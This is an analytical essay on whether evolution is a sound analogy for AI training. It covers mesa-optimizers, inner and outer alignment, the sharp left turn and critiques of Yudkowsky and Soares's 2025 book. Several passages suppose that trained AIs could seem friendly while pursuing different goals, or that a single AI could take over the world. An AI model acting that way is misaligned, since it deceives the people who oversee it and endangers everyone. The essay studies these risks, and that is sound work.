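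"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes humans' objective function as "stored in the human brain", but doesn't say where evolution's is stored. This is a problem if a base optimizer has to meet the paper's definition of an optimizer, as the glossary requires. But natural selection does have a base objective in the main text's looser sense.

A base optimizer also has to search through algorithms, and it isn't obvious that evolution does. Hubinger and colleagues point out that deep learning sets a network's parameters directly, while evolution selects strings of DNA that shape a brain only indirectly. Brains also learn a great deal after birth, so a genome is arguably more like the set-up for a training run than a trained network.

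Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that the real situation is more complicated and that the comparison won't survive intense scrutiny. They call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". For it to be an existence proof, evolution has to be a real base optimizer, not just similar to one in some useful way. If it isn't, human brains can't prove that base optimizers sometimes produce mesa-optimizers, though they still prove that variation and selection can produce something that searches for ways to reach its own goals.

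### Three ways to resolve the inconsistency

One option is to keep the strict definition and call evolution a selection process instead of a base optimizer. But a mesa-optimizer is by definition an algorithm that a base optimizer found, so human brains would no longer be mesa-optimizers, however much planning they do. In 2019 that would have removed the paper's most vivid example. The Sokoban network may now be a replacement, although its goals are much simpler than a person's. Withdrawing the label could also mislead people into thinking that every argument from evolution fails.

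Another option is to loosen the definition of an optimizer, for example by requiring only that people can work out the objective from the mechanism. But the definition of a mesa-optimizer uses the same word, so the change would also affect organisms and trained networks. A shoot that bends towards a window makes a series of small corrections, and anyone who understands how it grows can work out where it will end up. It would count as an optimizer for the same reason as a thermostat, and the contrast between plants and people would largely disappear.

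Loosening only the term "base optimizer" to cover any process in which a consistent criterion influences which algorithms result would be less disruptive. Evolution and SGD would both qualify, and the test for mesa-optimizers would stay strict. The name would be confusing, though, because a base optimizer would no longer have to be an optimizer.

In the footnote, Hubinger and colleagues keep the label as an analogy. This doesn't require changing any definitions, but anyone who argues from the analogy has to show that evolution and AI training share whatever makes the conclusion true. That requirement is easy to forget once the label is in use. Later in the paper, they call evolution "the base optimizer" when comparing it with deep learning, without repeating the warning. Still, keeping the label as an analogy seems better than changing a definition to fit one example, as long as people check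 that evolution and AI training share the properties relevant to each argument.

One way to check is to ask, as Byrnes asked Fowler, whether the argument depends on a given difference between evolution and AI training. Byrnes calls skipping this test "analogy-target policing". For example, Shakespeare can compare someone to a summer's day even though people don't end at sunset. But Byrnes thinks we can learn little from the human example about how likely an AI disaster is, because different optimization algorithms can have different properties.

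### Goals that differ from the selection criterion

The most modest argument from evolution is that selection can produce a goal-directed system whose goals differ from what it was selected for. Hubinger and colleagues suggest why such systems appear and why their goals differ.

Their explanation of why such systems appear is that a base optimizer can either tune a separate rule for every situation or produce a system that works out what to do when a situation arises. Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different response. The base optimizer has P units of optimization power, where each unit cuts the remaining possibilities in half. It costs f(x) units to produce a system that can supply x units by itself in any situation. If the base optimizer spreads the rest evenly, each situation gets

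(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x.

For example, if P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x², the best value of x with 10 situations is 0.5, and nearly all the optimization comes from tuning. With 100 situations, the best value is 5, and each situation gets 12.5 units rather than the 10 it would get from tuning alone. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but they use the idea behind it to explain why animals with nervous systems can behave in more complicated ways than plants. That idea requires selection to narrow down the possibilities, but not to represent a criterion.

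"Risks from Learned Optimization" explains that human goals differ from evolution's selection criterion because proxies are easier to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Simply disliking pain is much easier. Early humans also had no way to learn from their senses that DNA existed. Wanting food, company and sex worked well enough because these things usually led to descendants. This explanation requires a fairly stable link between the proxies and the selection criterion while selection is happening, but it doesn't require anything to represent the criterion.

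The same gap can arise when someone has written the objective down. In another example from the paper, an agent's reward depends on whether a lamp is on, and the only way to turn it on is to press a button that works after a ten-second delay. An agent whose objective is light and an agent whose objective is pressing buttons will both press as often as they can, so training that selects by behaviour can't favour one over the other. This would still be true if the training hardware gave the same rewards without containing any rule about the lamp.

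Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on an exact loss function doesn't give the AI an internal representation of that function to pursue. This claim is about the trained system, not the training process, so his argument doesn't depend on whether natural selection represents fitness.

Evolution shows that selection can produce goals that differ from the selection criterion, but a single example doesn't show how often this happens. Natural selection shaped brains only through genes, which may matter here. It had to fit what it built into about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly and can store far more.

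People draw two different conclusions from this. Yudkowsky and Soares think genuine friendship was a simple way for a few genes to make people seem like good friends. An AI with room for a huge number of conversational patterns could seem friendly without being a friend, so they expect AIs to be less like us than the comparison with evolution might suggest. Hubinger and colleagues think the narrow route may have favoured mesa-optimizers, because a general search procedure takes less space than a long list of responses. Deep learning lacks that pressure, which is a reason to expect it to produce fewer mesa-optimizers. Both conclusions could be right, and neither depends on whether an objective is explicit.

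### How far have people moved from evolution's objective?

A stronger argument is that people are badly misaligned with evolution's objective, so AIs may end up badly misaligned with ours. In a 2022 essay, Soares wrote that apes eat because they are hungry, not because they have reasoned about their genes. When humans became able to reason about genes, they didn't start eating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, he said that people's taste for sugar and fat once led them to eat healthily but now leads them to Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what people pursued and what helped them survive became a large one after a "technological upgrade".

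We can't say how large the difference is without saying what evolution's objective was. Kaj Sotala, who thinks that fitness measures selection and isn't its target, accepts a weak version of the argument, that an AI's behaviour might change by some unknown amount in new conditions. He rejects the strong version, that human history shows AIs will go catastrophically wrong by default. He thinks the strong version requires evolution to have consistently optimized for one thing. If it didn't, our present behaviour might not be a departure from anything.

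Sotala also thinks that human motives have changed less than human behaviour. People have long hated disease and gone on voyages of exploration. Someone from the distant past might not understand how vaccines work, but would understand why people wanted to get rid of smallpox.

One critic replied that this is why old motives can be dangerous. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death don't specify particular actions, so they can lead to completely new behaviour when people learn more or gain new powers. For most of human history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then suddenly people did. On this view it doesn't matter whether evolution had a single objective, as long as it produced some abstract motives. The reply seems right about AI, since an AI whose motives hadn't changed could still do something disastrous once it had new options. But it doesn't support the claim that people are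 far from evolution's objective, because it is no longer about that objective.

Sotala adds that developers, unlike evolution, could train an AI for one explicit goal from the beginning. This is a rare case in the debate where a written objective would help, because developers can keep it fixed throughout training. But the lamp example shows that a fixed rule can still reward an agent that wants something else.

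Jacob Cannell takes the opposite approach in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* and accepts that evolution has an objective, roughly the number of copies of a species' genes. By that measure, humans are an enormous success. If a typical species of great ape scores 1, Cannell gives humans more than 10,000. He also argues that if intelligence often made species stop reproducing, we might have found the ruins of other civilizations that died out this way. (Species like that may never have existed in the first place, so the absence of ruins is weak evidence.)

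The commenter TekhneMakre objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that increase the total. Suppose that animals without gene A leave 1.10 − 0.20*p* offspring each, where *p* is the share of animals that carry the gene, and carriers always leave 0.05 more. The gene spreads at every value of *p*. When it is rare, carriers leave about 1.15 offspring. When every animal has it, the gene has succeeded completely by relative frequency, but each animal leaves only 0.95 offspring. A population of a million would then shrink to about 6,000 in a hundred generations, which is a disaster by Cannell's measure.

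TekhneMakre thinks people plainly fail if success is measured by relative frequency, because many knowingly have fewer children than they could. Another commenter objected that relative frequency leads to absurd results too, since a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten would get a perfect score if all ten carried it. Cannell replied that such a gene could fail in the long run by being too successful, and that this creates selection above the level of the single gene for defences against such genes. He also said the exact measure doesn't matter to him, because humans aren't a failure by any reasonable one.

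TekhneMakre seems to be right about how selection works within a species. But relative frequency can't measure how well the human species as a whole has done, because the shares of competing gene variants always add up to 100%. We can only use it to compare variants, or to compare what a person does with what would have spread that person's genes more. Cannell asks whether the species has thrived, while TekhneMakre asks whether people pursue what selection favours.

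Which question matters for AI depends partly on how many AIs there are. If there are many with slightly different goals, an average over the population may be informative. Cannell accepts elsewhere that his comparison no longer holds if a single AI takes over the world. That would be more like giving one medieval person magical control over everything, and he thinks it would carry a high risk of disaster.

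Yudkowsky and Soares answer a version of Cannell's argument in *A lot of people want kids. So aren't humans "aligned" with natural selection after all?* They think most people care about family, love and children, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but not about genes as such. They expect that many people would give up their genomes for longer and healthier lives if technology one day allowed it. This choice is a good test of what people want because it separates having children from passing on genes, which until now have gone together. But nobody has been able to make the choice yet, so the test depends on a prediction.

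People's motives seem to differ from every objective these writers suggest. Hardly anyone tries to maximize either the number of copies of human genes or the relative frequency of their own. Byrnes adds that the changing targets of selection don't matter much here, since the drives for love and friendship were stable in early humans. But the size of the difference depends on which objective someone chooses, and the argument about how badly misaligned AIs will be relies on that size.

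### Why human abilities grew so fast

Soares's essay also predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. It compares this to human civilization, which developed in a tiny fraction of the time that brains took to evolve.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks that this happened because of culture and didn't require a sudden improvement in brains. Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Once people could pass on what they learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived.

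AI developers don't train models this way. Pope argues that, to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, they would have to do three things:

- create an inner learner with an objective that includes nothing about human values;
- give it about a billion times as much optimization power as the outer process;
- let it run without any supervision or limits.

Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer learning loop, but never at close to this ratio. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner-loop computation.

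Pope's objection passes Byrnes's test, because the argument for a sharp left turn depends on how fast the two processes work and on what survives from one generation to the next. Writing down a fitness function wouldn't change either of these. Even if every wolf's genome contained an exact statement of its fitness, what a wolf learned about hunting would still be lost when it died.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a written dialogue about AI risk, a pessimist admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ but doesn't think the differences affect the lessons he draws. He brings up human evolution because it is the only known case of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. That is a fair answer if the lesson is that this can happen, but it doesn't address Pope's point about how suddenly it would happen.

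Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress in AI. It could come from AIs helping with AI research, or from AIs collecting their own training data, which he considers riskier because it could gradually move them away from human values. He lists eight methods for making models behave as people want and eleven recent technical advances, and doesn't expect any of the advances to ruin any of the methods. He hasn't tested all 88 combinations, and he recommends that researchers start testing them.

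Pope also denies that people's taste for ice cream is an example of a trained system meeting new conditions. A person who grows up near an ice-cream shop learns to like ice cream there, while someone in the ancestral environment would have learned other tastes. He sees these as two separate training runs, not as one system trained in the past and moved to the present. But if evolution trained the genome, modern childhood is a new environment for it. Both descriptions make sense, but under the second, the genome is closer to an AI's training set-up than to a finished model, so it is a less direct guide to what a finished model will do in new situations.

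### Objectives and their authors

An AI can also go wrong because its developers write down the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues use *outer alignment* for the match between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal, and *inner alignment* for the match between the mesa-objective and the base objective.

Evolution can't illustrate outer alignment because nobody intended natural selection to produce anything. If an answer key lists 8 when the right answer is 7, the developers can compare the key with what they meant and correct it. No such comparison is possible when dark moths survive better than pale ones, because nobody meant selection to favor either. A mismatch between an objective and what its developers intended is easier to find when the objective is written down, but it can also occur without a written objective, as when people who rate a language model's answers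 by taste reward something its developers didn't want.

In selective breeding, unlike natural selection, a person chooses the goal. According to *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. A farmer who wants valuable wool but records only fleece weight may end up with heavy, coarse fleeces, which would be a failure of outer alignment. A dog bred to protect a family might instead just enjoy barking at strangers, which is closer to a failure of inner alignment.

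Breeders can also see that something has gone wrong and choose different parents, just as developers can change a model's training. But breeders start with animals that already have hunger, fear and other drives from natural selection, while a new network's parameters usually start as random numbers. Well-behaved dogs therefore don't show that training a network from scratch will produce good motives.

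### Evolution in the 2025 book and the replies to it

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025. Its thesis, quoted in full in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", relies on a comparison with evolution. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that the comparison is a warning against the natural idea that developers who keep selecting for friendly AIs will get friendly AIs. A Lawfare review describes the book's conclusion that even if training favours helpful and honest systems, those systems could develop strange goals that lead to dangerous behaviour in new environments.

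In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call natural selection and gradient descent "optimizers that blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". This definition is much looser than the 2019 one because it doesn't mention a represented objective. It suits their argument, which is about the difference between an organism's outward behaviour and what it wants.

*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, paraphrases the book's argument as mainly about prediction. Even if we know that a mind came from evolution or training, we can predict little about what it will want in a different setting. It would have been very hard to predict that people would like ice cream or that peacocks would like enormous tails. This version doesn't depend on evolution having a determinate objective, because a taste for ice cream is surprising whether or not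 it is bad for anyone's fitness. But it proves less, since an unpredictable goal isn't necessarily harmful.

The book's other food example is sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. It seems to show that people want sweetness and not the energy that sweetness used to signal. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, a reader objects that sucralose brings us closer to evolution's goals. This is plausible where food is plentiful and too much sugar makes people ill, but sucralose would be useless in a famine. The same choice can therefore count as aligned or misaligned depending on the environment.

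Other critics accept that the comparison may illustrate a danger but deny that it is much evidence for one. The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks that evolution is a fine way to explain to a layperson that training doesn't automatically produce the intended behaviour in new conditions, but a bad guide to how hard alignment will be. *review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* calls the step from strange preferences in animals to seriously misaligned AIs "barely justified". Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an analogy where they need evidence, and that they don't present a theory that data could show to be false. (Mechanize is a company that makes training environments for AI, so it has a commercial interest in the question.)

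*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the argument to estimating the casualties in the Russo-Ukrainian war from the fact that most wars have fewer than a million. Almost any direct evidence about this war would be more useful. Similarly, a broad comparison with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, when there were no systems like today's to examine, but researchers can now study real models. This objection is persuasive about present systems. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they are worried about AIs much more capable than any researchers can examine, and that evidence from weaker ones might not carry over, but human evolution isn't direct evidence about those AIs either.

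The comparison between evolution and AI training deserves more trust if it also predicts things unrelated to disaster. One critic said that natural selection had never helped predict how any version of SGD works. A supporter of the comparison replied with several parallels in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*. For instance, people who design inputs to fool a network can usually beat the defences against them, and arms races are also common in evolution. More tentatively, the supporter suggested that language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt resembles the evolution of brains that learn. These parallels are interesting, but they match results that researchers already had. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise using biological analogies with care, and think that narrow, specific ones can sometimes help build intuition.
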